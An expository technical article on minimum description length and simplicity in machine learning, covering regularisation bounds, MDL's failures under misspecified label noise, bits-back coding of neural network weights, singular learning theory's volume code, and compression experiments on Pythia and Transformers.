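The sequel extends the argument to classes too complex for the original guarantee. The user divides a large class into a sequence of simpler ones and gives each a weight in advance, with the weights adding to at most 1. The learner then minimises the training error plus a penalty, which grows with the VC dimension of the class containing the hypothesis and shrinks as that class's weight increases. This is a form of regularisation. The argument's premises are that one must trade some fit for simplicity to get guarantees of this kind, and that one should aim for them.

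Sterkenburg argues that regularisation is worthwhile even when the user doesn't know whether good hypotheses come early in the sequence, because the possible gain is large and the possible loss small. One of his examples has 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. With 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, and leaving out a common constant, the error term is 0.101 when learning from the largest class without a penalty. With the penalty, it is 0.057 if the best hypothesis is in the 25th class and 0.104 if it appears only in the last.

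The class from which the learner picks its hypothesis is also informative. If the class is early in the sequence, the training error is trustworthy, so the user can rely on the hypothesis if the error is low or start again with different classes if it is high. A choice from a late class suggests that the sequence was a poor match for the problem.

Sterkenburg does not prove that every method with such guarantees must trade fit for simplicity. He makes no claim about less well understood techniques such as stopping training early. Very complex neural networks can predict well without explicit regularisation, which he leaves for later work.

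The argument gives less support to description length than to VC dimension. If every class in the sequence contains only one hypothesis, all the VC dimensions are equal and only the weights affect the penalty. Setting the weights to 2^(−L(h)) then gives the description-length bound. Sterkenburg says that description length is not a robust measure of simplicity, because it depends on the language. He quotes Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, who concede in their textbook that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

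The comparison of gains and losses is still a reason to prefer some hypotheses to others, but it supports any order of preference. In the recoding example, favouring one hypothesis lengthens the codeword for every other hypothesis by one bit, whether the favoured one is simple or complicated.

### A guarantee relative to the language

The guarantee that survives these objections can be stated exactly. Fix a prefix-free code before seeing the data, and let

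g(h) = √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

This is the permitted gap from Hoeffding's inequality, with 2/δ in place of 1/δ so that it holds in both directions. Choose the hypothesis with the smallest sum of training error and g(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen hypothesis satisfies

population error of the choice ≤ population error of h + 2g(h), for every h.

The factor of 2 arises because the chosen hypothesis has a sum no larger than that of any h, and the training error of h exceeds its population error by at most g(h).

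Suppose there are 10,000 examples and some rule is wrong only 2% of the time. With δ = 0.05, the limit for the chosen hypothesis depends on how long the good rule is:

| Description length of the good rule | Limit for the chosen hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 14% |
| 1,000 bits | 39% |
| 10,000 bits | above 100%, so vacuous |

The guarantee is therefore useful only if a good rule is short in the chosen language. The mathematics can't ensure this, but knowledge of the problem can make it more likely. Someone who knows that whether an email is spam usually depends on a few features of the sender can give short codewords to rules about those features. Kelly notes that machine learning practitioners widely recognise the need to tune an MDL code to the problem.

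Neural networks also seem to have a bias that suits many practical problems. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* cites experiments on Boolean functions, which map strings of yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. Networks learn the functions with low Kolmogorov complexity well, but these are a tiny fraction of all Boolean functions. Averaged over all of them, the networks do no better than chance. Keinath-Esmail and Louis therefore think the main question for AI is why the data people care about are so simple.

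## How the MDL selection rule behaves when labels are noisy

Minimising the two-part total finds the best available rule as examples accumulate if every label has the same independent chance of being wrong. With noise of a different structure, MDL can keep selecting a clearly worse rule no matter how many examples there are.

### Weighting the hypothesis

Suppose a hypothesis h gets k of the n training labels wrong. The weighted version of MDL that Zhu and Srebro study chooses the h that minimises

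λ L(h) + log₂ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k labels are the exceptions, and λ is a positive number that the user sets. Only hypotheses with a training error of at most one half are eligible. The second term is close to nH(k/n), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy in bits of a coin with bias p.

With λ = 1, the sum is the length of the two-part message, excluding the bits that state k, which are the same for every hypothesis. In the email example, the long rule takes 360 more bits to describe than the short one but saves 282 bits on exceptions, so the procedure would select it if λ were below 0.78. As λ approaches zero, the procedure selects the shortest rule that fits the training data perfectly, if there is one. When λ is very large, it selects the shortest hypothesis, almost regardless of how well it fits the data.

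Quinlan and Rivest in effect set λ to ½ when they counted each bit of the exceptions twice. This reduced the test error of their trees on two data sets, so a small λ can help when the code assigns overly long codewords to useful hypotheses. The theorems below concern the worst case over all codes and all sources of data.

A λ above 1 still corresponds to a valid code, because it lengthens every description and the weights 2^(−λL(h)) therefore add up to at most 1. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (2026) uses this fact in its proofs. When λ is below 1, the weights can add up to more than 1, and then no prefix-free code has the lengths λL(h).

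The same paper shows that a learner can overfit if it accepts any hypothesis whose total description length is within a fixed percentage of the minimum. For example, a record of 1,000 coin tosses takes about 1,000 bits under the hypothesis that the coin is fair. A hypothesis that stores the whole record takes about 1,019 bits, including a gamma codeword for the record's length, which is only about 2% more. But the stored record doesn't help predict the next toss.

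### When the noise model is right

A classifier outputs labels, not probabilities, so to analyse MDL as a statistical method, we can attach a noise model to each classifier. Under this model, each observed label differs from the classifier's output independently and with the same probability for every input. If we set that probability to the training error k/n, the ideal code length of the labels is nH(k/n). Minimising the total two-part code length is then nearly the same as finding the most probable combination of classifier and noise level.

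The main favourable result is about two-part codes for probability distributions in general. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, introduced a quantity called the index of resolvability and proved that it limits how slowly the selected distribution approaches the true one. If p is the true distribution, the index is

the minimum over q of L(q)/n + KL(p‖q),

where q ranges over the distributions that have codewords, and the relative entropy KL is in bits. The index is small if some distribution with a short description is close to the truth, so the truth itself doesn't need a codeword.

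Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and the code has a 5-bit codeword for a bias of 25% and a 12-bit codeword for 30%. The relative entropy between the two biases is 0.0092 bits per toss. With 100 tosses, a bias of 25% minimises the sum of codeword length per toss and relative entropy, at 0.05 + 0.0092 = 0.059 bits. With 1,000 tosses, a bias of 30% gives the minimum, 0.012 bits. The change comes at about 760 tosses, where the total relative entropy equals the 7 extra bits in the longer codeword.

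The classical theorem requires a slightly heavier penalty than a plain code length. In Grünwald and Roos's statement of the condition, the sum of 2^(−ηL(q)) over all q must be finite for some η below 1. Elias's gamma code for the integers meets this condition because its codewords have about 2 log₂ i bits. His delta code does not, because its lengths exceed log₂ i by too little. Multiplying the lengths of any prefix-free code by a λ above 1 also satisfies the condition. Later work weakened the requirement, and Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, derived bounds for finite samples. Grünwald and Roos find it ironic that the general condition for convergence suffices for every η below 1 but not for η = 1, the value most in keeping with MDL.

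For classification with the right noise model, λ = 1 eventually leads to the best rule. But Zhu and Srebro point out that no single rate of convergence covers all problems. For any number of examples, there is a problem on which MDL still has noticeably more error than the best rule. If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, they can guarantee only that the limit of this worst-case error, as the number of examples grows, is at most 18%.

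### A problem on which more data do not help

Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, constructed a source of data on which MDL with λ = 1 never settles on the best rule. Each input is an endless list of bits, and each rule predicts the label by copying one particular bit. Here is the construction with a best rule that is wrong 10% of the time and other rules that are wrong 20% of the time:

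1. A fair coin decides the label.
2. The good rule's bit equals the label with probability 90%.
3. With probability 40%, the example is "hard", and every other bit is an independent coin toss. Otherwise the example is "easy", and every other bit equals the label.

Suppose the code lists the rules with the good one first and gives them delta codewords. Among 10,000 examples, about 4,000 are hard. A particular bad rule gets all of the hard ones right by luck with probability 2^(−4,000), but the list is infinite, so such a rule should appear around position 2^4,000. Its codeword takes about 4,023 bits, and it has no exceptions to list. The good rule's codeword takes one bit, but its roughly 1,000 exceptions take 4,684 bits to list. MDL therefore selects the lucky rule, which will be wrong on 20% of new examples.

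With ten times as many examples, the good rule's total rises to about 46,900 bits and the lucky rule's to about 40,000, so the lucky rule's lead grows from 660 bits to almost 6,900. The winner is a different lucky rule, further down the list, but its error rate on new data is the same.

If the best rule has error e, the construction works for bad rules with any error from e up to H(e)/2, which is 23.4% when e is 10%. The two errors can differ by as much as 16 percentage points, when e is 20%. For large n, the probability that MDL picks a bad rule is at least 1 − 3 exp(−2√n), so failure becomes practically certain as the sample size n grows.

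The code affects how bad the result can be. For rules far down the list, gamma codewords are about twice as long as delta codewords. This lowers the limit in this construction to H(e)/4, or 11.7% for a rule with 10% error. Gamma codewords satisfy Barron and Cover's condition on the penalty, so that condition alone does not prevent the failure.

Good prior knowledge does not help either. Grünwald and Langford draw the best rule at random from the prior and then build the problem around it. The prior therefore gives each rule its true probability of being best, but MDL still ends up at least five percentage points worse than a consistent method.

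A full Bayesian learner, which averages over hypotheses, has the problem too. When the best rule is wrong 20% of the time, a version of the construction pushes the learner's error to almost 26%. Its error can be bounded through code length. Whenever the learner predicts the wrong label, it has given the true one a probability of at most ½, so encoding that label takes at least one bit. If the best rule has error rate e, the total code length for n labels is at most about nH(e) bits, where H is the binary entropy, so the learner's average error rate while learning cannot stay above H(e). This guarantee is weak: when the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, the bound is 46.9%.

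### Why the noise model fails

If the labels really came from the good rule with independent 10% noise, then by the Kraft inequality any code fixed in advance would have a probability of at most 2^(−600) of saving 600 bits compared with the ideal length. In the construction, MDL routinely saves more than that, which is only possible because the noise model is misspecified, meaning that the labels don't actually follow it.

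It is false because the other bits contain information about the label that the good rule doesn't use. A predictor that read the whole list could recognise the easy examples, on which all the other bits agree, and copy those bits, then use the good rule's bit on the hard examples. It would be wrong only 4% of the time, but no rule on the list makes predictions this way.

MDL can fail even when the best predictor is among the candidates. Grünwald and Langford describe a variant where the good rule is always right on easy examples and wrong on 25% of hard ones. Its overall error is still 10%, and no predictor can beat it. The noise model is still false because the noise rate now depends on the input, and MDL still picks a bad rule. Real labels often have this kind of noise. A person sorting email, for instance, makes more mistakes on borderline messages than on obvious ones.

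In *Safe learning*, Grünwald (2010) restates the example with a false distribution that is very close to the truth and has half the prior probability.

When several people told Grünwald and Langford that their learning problem was unnatural, the two agreed that it was unlikely to occur in practice but thought that related problems might. They also asked three Bayesians whether they would really attach this noise model to a classifier, and all three said yes. According to Grünwald and Roos, later research found the same failure in linear regression, which is a more natural setting, and with some real data sets. If there are finitely many models to choose from, MDL eventually finds the best one, but it may select very bad ones even for fairly large samples.

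Poor results in practice can have other causes. In an earlier version of their paper, Grünwald and Langford discuss experiments by Kearns and colleagues in which two-part MDL classified badly. Other researchers attributed this to a code that ignored how precisely the parameters needed to be stated, and reported good results with a slightly different code.

### The worst case for every λ

Grünwald and Langford left open how badly MDL could do. Zhu and Srebro found the exact worst-case error for every fixed λ, over all codes and all sources, in the limit of unlimited data. Their worst-case problems have no easy examples: the good rule has error e, and every bad rule is wrong on each example independently with probability q.

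A bad rule fits all n examples with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the first to do so has a codeword of about n log₂(1/(1 − q)) bits. It beats the good rule if λ times that length is less than nH(e). Solving for q gives the worst limiting error when λ is at most 1:

1 − 2^(−H(e)/λ).

When λ is above 1, perfect rules are no longer the most dangerous competitors. A bad rule with training error p first appears around position 2^(n KL(p‖q)), where KL is again in bits. Its weighted total is about n times λ KL(p‖q) + H(p). The worst limiting error is the value of q that satisfies

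H(e) = the minimum over p of λ KL(p‖q) + H(p),

and the minimum occurs at p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^(λ/(λ − 1))).

For a best rule with 10% error, H(e) is 0.469 and the formulas give these values:

| λ | Worst limiting error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.8% |
| 1 | 27.8% |
| 2 | 16.6% |
| 5 | 12.2% |
| 10 | 11.0% |

At λ = 2, the selected rule can have a training error of 3.8% and still be wrong on 16.6% of new examples. If λ is below 0.469, the worst-case limit is above 50%, which is worse than guessing, and it approaches 100% as λ goes to zero. Particular codes can do much better. Zhu and Srebro cite earlier work by Manoj and Srebro on choosing the shortest program that fits the data perfectly, which corresponds to λ = 0. In that case, the limit for a rule with 10% error is 27.8% instead of 100%.

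With λ = 1 or more, the limit is always below 50% if the best rule is better than guessing. Zhu and Srebro call such overfitting "tempered". But when there is little noise, the error can be many times that of the best rule. With λ = 1, the limit can be 5.4% when the best rule has 1% error, and 0.8% when it has 0.1% error.

### Why the error bound still holds

The description-length bound remains true in all these examples. Here are the two rules from Grünwald and Langford's construction again, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05:

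| Rule | Description | Exceptions | MDL total | Limit on population error | Actual population error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 bit | 4,684 bits | 4,685 bits | 11.4% | 10% |
| Lucky | 4,023 bits | none | 4,023 bits | 27.9% | 20% |

Both limits are correct and rank the two rules in the right order. MDL still selects the lucky rule because it minimises total description length, not the limit. It accepts a rule of up to 4,684 bits if that rule avoids the exceptions, but a rule of that length with no training errors has a limit of 32.5%. More data do not lower the lucky rule's limit, because its description grows in proportion to the number of examples. The good rule's description stays at one bit, so its limit approaches 10% as the data grow.

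Zhu and Srebro use a bound of this kind to prove that the error can't exceed their worst-case limit. With high probability, the relative entropy between a rule's training error and its population error is at most L(h)/n, plus a term that vanishes as n grows. Multiplying this bound by λ and adding H(training error) to both sides makes the right-hand side nearly equal to the weighted MDL objective divided by n. The selected rule minimises that objective, so its right-hand side is no larger than the good rule's, which approaches H(e). The left-hand side has the form λ KL(p‖q) + H(p), which gives the equation above.

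### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to choose the rule with the lowest error bound. The chosen rule's error then approaches that of the best available rule as examples accumulate, by the guarantee given earlier for this method. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this kind of selection rule MDL in their textbook, although Sterkenburg notes that it is only loosely related to the methods in the MDL literature.

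A larger λ also helps. In the example above, λ = 2 would raise the lucky rule's total to 8,046 bits and the good rule's to only 4,686. But no fixed λ works for every problem, as the table of worst cases shows. To guarantee convergence, λ has to grow with the sample, though more slowly than n/log n. Zhu and Srebro show that the expected error then exceeds that of a rule h by at most a constant times

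1/λ + λ(L(h) + log₂ n)/n + √((log₂ n)³/n),

as long as the error of h is not close to 50%. The first term is the cost of overfitting, and the second is the cost of penalising the good rule too heavily. They balance when λ is √(n/(L(h) + log₂ n)). For a 100-bit rule, that is about 9 with 10,000 examples and about 91 with a million. The user doesn't need to know L(h), because any λ proportional to √n leads to the best rule eventually. If λ grows faster than n, the penalty overwhelms the data, and the error can approach 50% even when a perfect rule is available.

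Bayesian statisticians make the same adjustment by down-weighting the likelihood, which is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data. They raise it to a power η, usually below 1, before multiplying by the prior. Taking negative logarithms gives L(h) + ηL(D | h), and minimising this is equivalent to weighted MDL with λ = 1/η. Grünwald and Roos explain that when the model is misspecified, a small enough η makes large savings over the best hypothesis improbable again. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot learn η from the data, but Grünwald and van Ommen developed an algorithm called Safe Bayes that can.

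Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, find the same worst-case curve for PAC-Bayes learners with a penalty of λ KL(Q‖P), even when the prior is continuous. They also explain that changing λ is equivalent to changing the prior on the noise level. With λ = 2 and 1,000 examples, the corresponding prior gives about 2^500 times as much weight to a noise level of 50% as to a noise level of zero, and the ratio grows with the sample size. Any prior on the noise level that stays fixed as data arrive fails in the same way as λ = 1. A Bayesian who wants the guarantee therefore has to let the prior depend on the sample size, which departs from ordinary Bayesian practice.

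Another approach is to use a model that can describe the noise correctly. For decision trees, statisticians often allow a separate noise rate in each leaf, which avoids the misspecification but makes the set of models much larger. For other classifiers, allowing for every way the noise might depend on the input could require far more data.

Adding all weighted averages of the existing models may not improve classification. Theorems suggest that MDL and Bayesian methods then converge to the distribution closest to the true one, but Grünwald and Langford show that this distribution may classify worse than a single rule. In their example, three rules are each always right on a different third of the examples. On each example, the other two rules both copy the same coin toss, so each rule is wrong a third of the time overall. The closest average gives the three rules equal weight and therefore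 follows the majority, which is wrong whenever the shared toss is wrong, or half the time.

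## Measuring the description length of a network's weights

Under a fixed-length code, the description length of a neural network is the number of weights times the number of bits per weight. This count includes the last bit of every weight, even if changing it would not affect the network's predictions. A better code represents each weight only as precisely as the predictions require.

### How precise a weight has to be

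Suppose a weight can lie between −1 and 1. If the network predicts equally well when the weight is wrong by up to 0.01, then 100 evenly spaced values are enough, and identifying one takes 6.6 bits. If the weight can be wrong by up to 0.25, four values are enough, and identifying one takes 2 bits. A weight that has no effect on the predictions needs no bits.

Coarser rounding shortens L(h) but usually makes the predictions slightly worse, which lengthens L(D | h). Let c be the curvature of the loss at the weight's best value, meaning the second derivative of the average loss per example. If the permitted values are a distance s apart, the mean squared rounding error is s²/12. Over n examples this adds about ncs²/24 to the total loss, in natural-log units, while stating the weight takes ln(1/s) plus a constant. The sum is smallest when

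s = √(12/(cn)).

For the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the curvature c is 1/σ², which gives the spacing that Wallace and Boulton found in 1968. With 10,000 examples and a curvature of 1, the spacing is 0.035 and the weight takes about 5.9 bits. With the same number of examples and a curvature of 0.01, the spacing is ten times as wide and the weight takes about 2.5 bits.

### Noisy weights and bits-back coding

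Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, built this trade-off into training. They began by encoding each weight with a code based on a Gaussian centred on zero. If the width of the Gaussian is fixed, the code length grows with the square of the weight, so minimising the total description length amounts to weight decay, a standard technique that penalises large weights. But this method encodes every weight to the same tolerance, which they called "a terrible waste of bits".

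Their alternative replaces each weight with a Gaussian distribution Q, which has its own mean and standard deviation. A wide Q means that the weight's exact value matters little. The sender and receiver also share a prior distribution P for the weight. They then communicate as follows:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a precise value w from Q.
2. The sender transmits w using a code based on P, followed by the training labels encoded with the resulting network.
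3. The receiver, who now has all the training data, runs the same learning algorithm and reconstructs Q.
4. From Q and w, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used.

Those random bits could have carried another useful message, so the sender subtracts them from the total, a method called bits-back coding. If the precise values are a tiny distance t apart, transmitting w takes −log₂(tP(w)) bits, and the receiver recovers −log₂(tQ(w)) of them. The spacing t cancels, so the average net length is the mean of log₂(Q(w)/P(w)), which is KL(Q‖P) in bits.

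Suppose P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Q has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and t is about a millionth. Transmitting the weight takes 21.5 bits on average, but the receiver recovers 18.7 of them, so the net length is 2.8 bits. If Q had a standard deviation of 0.01, the net length would be 6.1 bits. If the weight had no effect on the predictions, Q could equal P and the net length would be zero.

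Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit Wallace with introducing the method in 1990. The net length is also the divergence that appears in a PAC-Bayes bound. Such a bound requires a prior fixed before the data, but Hinton and van Camp let the prior adapt to the weights during training. They ignored the few bits needed to state the adapted prior.

They tested the method by predicting how effective certain peptides (short chains of amino acids) are from 128 measurements of each molecule. The network had 521 weights and only 105 training examples. On 420 other molecules, its squared error was 28.6% of the error from always guessing the average, compared with 31.7% for the same network with carefully tuned weight decay and 96.7% with no penalty on its weights.

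Hinton and van Camp had to start with a weak penalty on the description length of the weights and raise it gradually to get this result. When they applied the full penalty from the start, training soon produced a network that predicted the same value for every molecule. This useless network had the shortest total description of any they found, which they called "a serious embarrassment" either for MDL or for their way of describing weights.

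### Flat minima and rescaled weights

*Flat Minima* (1997), by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, presents an algorithm that looks for a flat minimum, a large connected region of weight settings where the error is low and nearly constant. Weights in a sharp minimum must be stated more precisely, which takes more bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used MDL to argue that networks in flat minima are simple and should overfit less.

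Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that flatness can change while the network's predictions stay the same. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights going into these units by a positive number α multiplies their output by α, and dividing the outgoing weights by α cancels the change.

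For example, if a unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight raises the final output by 10%. Rescaling with α = 10 makes the incoming weight 10 and the outgoing weight 0.1, so adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight doubles the output. The loss then has 100 times as much curvature in that direction, although the original and rescaled networks make identical predictions on all inputs.

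One can make the largest curvature at almost any minimum as high as one likes by choosing α. Measuring the volume of the flat region instead does not solve the problem. Each minimum lies in an endless valley of equivalent settings because α can be any positive number, and Dinh and colleagues prove that the flat region has infinite volume for every minimum. They acknowledge that the flatter minima found by standard algorithms have tended to generalise better, but argue that flatness gives no information about generalisation unless one first specifies how the parameters represent the network.

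One reply is to correct the measure of flatness. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies a curvature-based measure by the squared size of the weights. In the example, rescaling multiplies the curvature for the outgoing weight by 100 and divides the square of that weight by 100, so the product stays the same.

Another reply is to measure tolerance by how much the network's predictions change. Dinh and colleagues themselves note that KL divergence doesn't depend on the choice of parameters. All settings that give nearly the same predictions can then count as one hypothesis, with a single description length.

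### The volume code

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) construct such a code using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings can produce the same predictions.

Let W be the set of permitted parameter settings, with a finite volume Vol(W). Each setting gives a probability distribution over possible data. For a distribution p and a tolerance ε, let V(p, ε) be the volume of all the settings whose distributions have a KL divergence from p of at most ε. The description length of p is

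L(p) = log₂(Vol(W) / V(p, ε)).

2^(−L(p)) is the probability that a setting drawn uniformly from W falls within the tolerance. If a thousandth of the settings do, the description length L(p) is about 10 bits.

The sender and receiver need a finite list of distributions where every distribution the network can produce is within ε of one on the list. If the regions around the listed distributions didn't overlap, their shares of the volume would add up to at most 1, and the Kraft inequality would guarantee a prefix-free code. In practice the regions overlap somewhat, so the formula is approximate and relies on the list being well spaced.

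Two settings that differ only by rescaling now have the same description length, because they produce the same distribution. Reparameterising the network could still change the volumes, but if it stretches or shrinks every part of W by no more than a fixed factor, it changes the description length by at most a fixed number of bits, however small ε is.

This length can also serve as the KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound. If P is uniform over W and Q is uniform over the region around p, KL(Q‖P) in bits equals L(p).

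### Why the length grows as λ log n

As ε shrinks, so does the volume. A theorem from algebraic geometry says that, for small ε, the volume is approximately

c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and is unrelated to the λ in weighted MDL. The multiplicity m is a positive integer, and c is a constant. Taking logarithms gives a description length of λ log₂(1/ε), minus a much smaller term when m is above 1, plus a constant.

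In a regular model, each distribution has only one parameter setting, and the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance from it. The region within tolerance is then an ellipsoid whose width in each of the d directions is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. In a singular model such as a neural network, λ is smaller than d/2, sometimes much smaller.

The tolerance ε must balance the two parts of the message. Describing the distribution takes about λ ln(1/ε) nats, and the imprecision adds at most about nε nats to the encoding of n examples. The sum is smallest at ε = λ/n, which is of order 1/n. At this tolerance, the description length in bits is λ log₂ n plus a constant, compared with (d/2) log₂ n for a regular model.

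If λ is 1, for example, the best tolerance is 1/n. A tolerance ten times larger would save 3.3 bits on the description but add about 13 bits to the data, while one ten times smaller would add 3.3 bits to the description and save at most 1.3 bits on the data. Finer precision helps little because the best-fitting distribution already differs from the true one by about 1/n through chance variation in the sample.

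Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part code of this kind exceeds the ideal length under the true distribution by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a term that stays bounded with high probability. The theorem assumes that the network can produce the true distribution and that the examples are independent. They call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, although it is more reasonable if each example is a whole chunk of text.

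### A redundant parameter

An example with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, illustrates the difference. Both lie between −1 and 1, so the total area is 4. Suppose first that both parameters matter, and the KL divergence from the true distribution is w₁² + w₂². The settings within the tolerance ε form a disc of area πε. With 10,000 examples and ε = 1/10,000, the description length is log₂(4/(πε)), or 13.6 bits.

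Now suppose w₂ is redundant, so the divergence is w₁². The settings within tolerance form a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long, with an area of 0.04. This is one hundredth of the total, so the description length is 6.6 bits. Specifying w₂ no longer takes any bits, and λ falls from 1 to ½.

Parameters can also be partly redundant. If the output depends only on the product w₁w₂ and the correct product is zero, either parameter can vary freely as long as the other is zero. The table includes this case and another in which the divergence is flatter still:

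| KL divergence | λ | Length with n = 10,000 | Length with n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 13.6 bits | 20.3 bits |
| w₁² | ½ | 6.6 bits | 10.0 bits |
| w₁²w₂² | ½, with m = 2 | 4.2 bits | 7.0 bits |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | ¼ | 2.4 bits | 4.0 bits |

In the last two cases, the curvature is zero in every direction at the point where both parameters are zero. Curvature alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases, although their volumes shrink at different rates.

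### The coefficient of a trained network

Training ends at a setting w*. The volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds that of w* by at most ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ for small ε, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient of w*. Different minima of the same network can have different coefficients, so which minimum gives the shortest total description can depend on the amount of data. Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0.50 bits per example and a coefficient of 10, while another has a loss of 0.49 bits and a coefficient of 100. Ignoring smaller terms, the first gives the shorter total description up to about 155,000 examples, and the second does after that.

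Researchers can't directly measure the volume of a region in a billion dimensions, so they estimate λ by making random moves around w* that favour settings with low loss. If a setting with excess loss K has a probability proportional to exp(−bK), and the volume grows as K^λ, the average excess loss is λ/b. Multiplying the observed average by b gives an estimate of λ. A penalty on the distance from w* keeps the moves local. The penalty uses ordinary distance between weights, so rescaling the weights can change the estimate without changing the true λ.

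The learning coefficient has a proven connection to generalisation for Bayesian learners, which average over parameter settings. Urdshals and colleagues note that the leading term in such a learner's expected excess loss on new data is λ/n. Most neural networks, however, are trained by gradient descent, which ends at a single setting.

### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues compared these estimates with how far they could compress real language models. They used Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text in the same order, and tested versions with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters at many stages of training. They compressed the models mainly by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. For each model, they found the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5.

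Models with larger estimated coefficients needed more values. Straight lines fitted this relationship closely over a wide range of training stages, with an R² of about 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Other forms of compression gave weaker evidence. When weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly fell as the coefficient rose, but it levelled off late in training for the largest model. Removing attention heads gave results too erratic to compare.

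The high R² is less decisive than it looks. The fits leave out some training stages, and both the coefficient and the required number of values generally rise during training, so some correlation is to be expected. The theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of values they plotted. Its formula is

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

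This formula assumes that a rounding cell with the same volume as the low-loss region will fit inside it. That can fail when the region is long and thin. In the example with a redundant parameter, a square with the same area as the strip has sides of 0.2, but the strip is only 0.02 wide. The formula therefore gives 3.3 bits per weight, but a grid with equal spacing in both directions needs 6.6.

The estimates are also implausibly small, in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters. With a coefficient of 500, a billion parameters and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives half a millionth of a bit per weight, whereas rounding each weight separately takes at least one bit per weight, even with only two possible values. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values among the problems with current estimates, which also change with the settings of the estimation method. They therefore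 rely on comparisons between stages of training for the same model.

These experiments test whether the coefficient predicts compressibility, not whether it predicts generalisation. During training, a more compressible network may not generalise better, since a network that has learned very little can be easy to compress.

### Short programs and robust programs

Among settings that fit equally well, a Bayesian learner with enough data prefers those with smaller λ. This is a preference for short descriptions under the volume code, but not simply for short programs.

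We can model a universal computer that may misread the program it is running. Each time it reads a particular symbol, it makes an error with a small probability u. These error probabilities are continuous parameters, so the program has a learning coefficient. We measure the misfit by the squared difference between the program's output probabilities and the correct ones.

If a symbol has no effect on the output, neither does u, and the symbol adds nothing to λ. This part of the preference matches the usual idea that programs should contain nothing unnecessary. If a single misreading can spoil the output, the misfit is proportional to u² and the symbol contributes ½. If the program still gives the right output after up to s misreadings of the symbol, the symbol contributes at most 1/(s + 2), so one that tolerates a single misreading contributes at most ⅓.

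Two programs of the same length can fit the data equally well but have different coefficients if only one of them can correct errors. The Bayesian learner then assigns the error-correcting program a higher posterior probability. It is unknown whether gradient descent is also more likely to find it.

### Codes for Transformers that approach Kolmogorov complexity

Description length under the volume code depends on the network's architecture, so a pattern with a short program may still have a long description. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, look for codes that avoid this problem in Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Ideally, a code's shortest two-part description would be longer than that of any other two-part code by at most a constant, whatever the data set. Minimising K(f) − log₂ Pr(labels | inputs, f)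 over all computable functions f would achieve this, where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f.

No single Transformer can do so, because it has a limited number of layers and can read only limited input. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a series of ever larger Transformers. They call the codes for such a series asymptotically optimal if each Transformer's shortest description is at most a constant longer than the shortest one using programs with matching limits on time and memory.

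The proof that such codes exist uses a compiler that turns programs into Transformer weights. Most of the weights form an interpreter, which simulates a universal computer. Extra symbols placed before the input hold the program. More layers let the interpreter run for longer, and more extra symbols leave room for longer programs. A prior can then assign a description length of 300 bits plus a constant to a Transformer that runs a 300-bit program, however many weights the Transformer has.

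This prior would be hard to use in training, so they also construct one that works with gradient descent. As in Hinton and van Camp's method, each weight has a distribution, and the description length is the sum of these distributions' KL divergences from the prior, which adapts during training. The prior is a mixture of Gaussians shared by a group of weights. For the weights that store the program, it has narrow peaks at −1 and +1, so each program bit takes one bit to state. Unused positions keep the prior distribution and take no bits. Every layer reuses the same weights, so the description doesn't grow with the number of layers.

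Storing a program bit as +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.01 takes one bit under the two-peaked prior, but would take 6.6 bits under a single Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Shaw and colleagues tested this objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The 100,000 training strings had up to 20 digits, and the test strings had 21 to 40. They compared networks that started from random weights with one that started from a hand-built solution:

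| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for weights | Bits for training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit the labels only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Total description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Total description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

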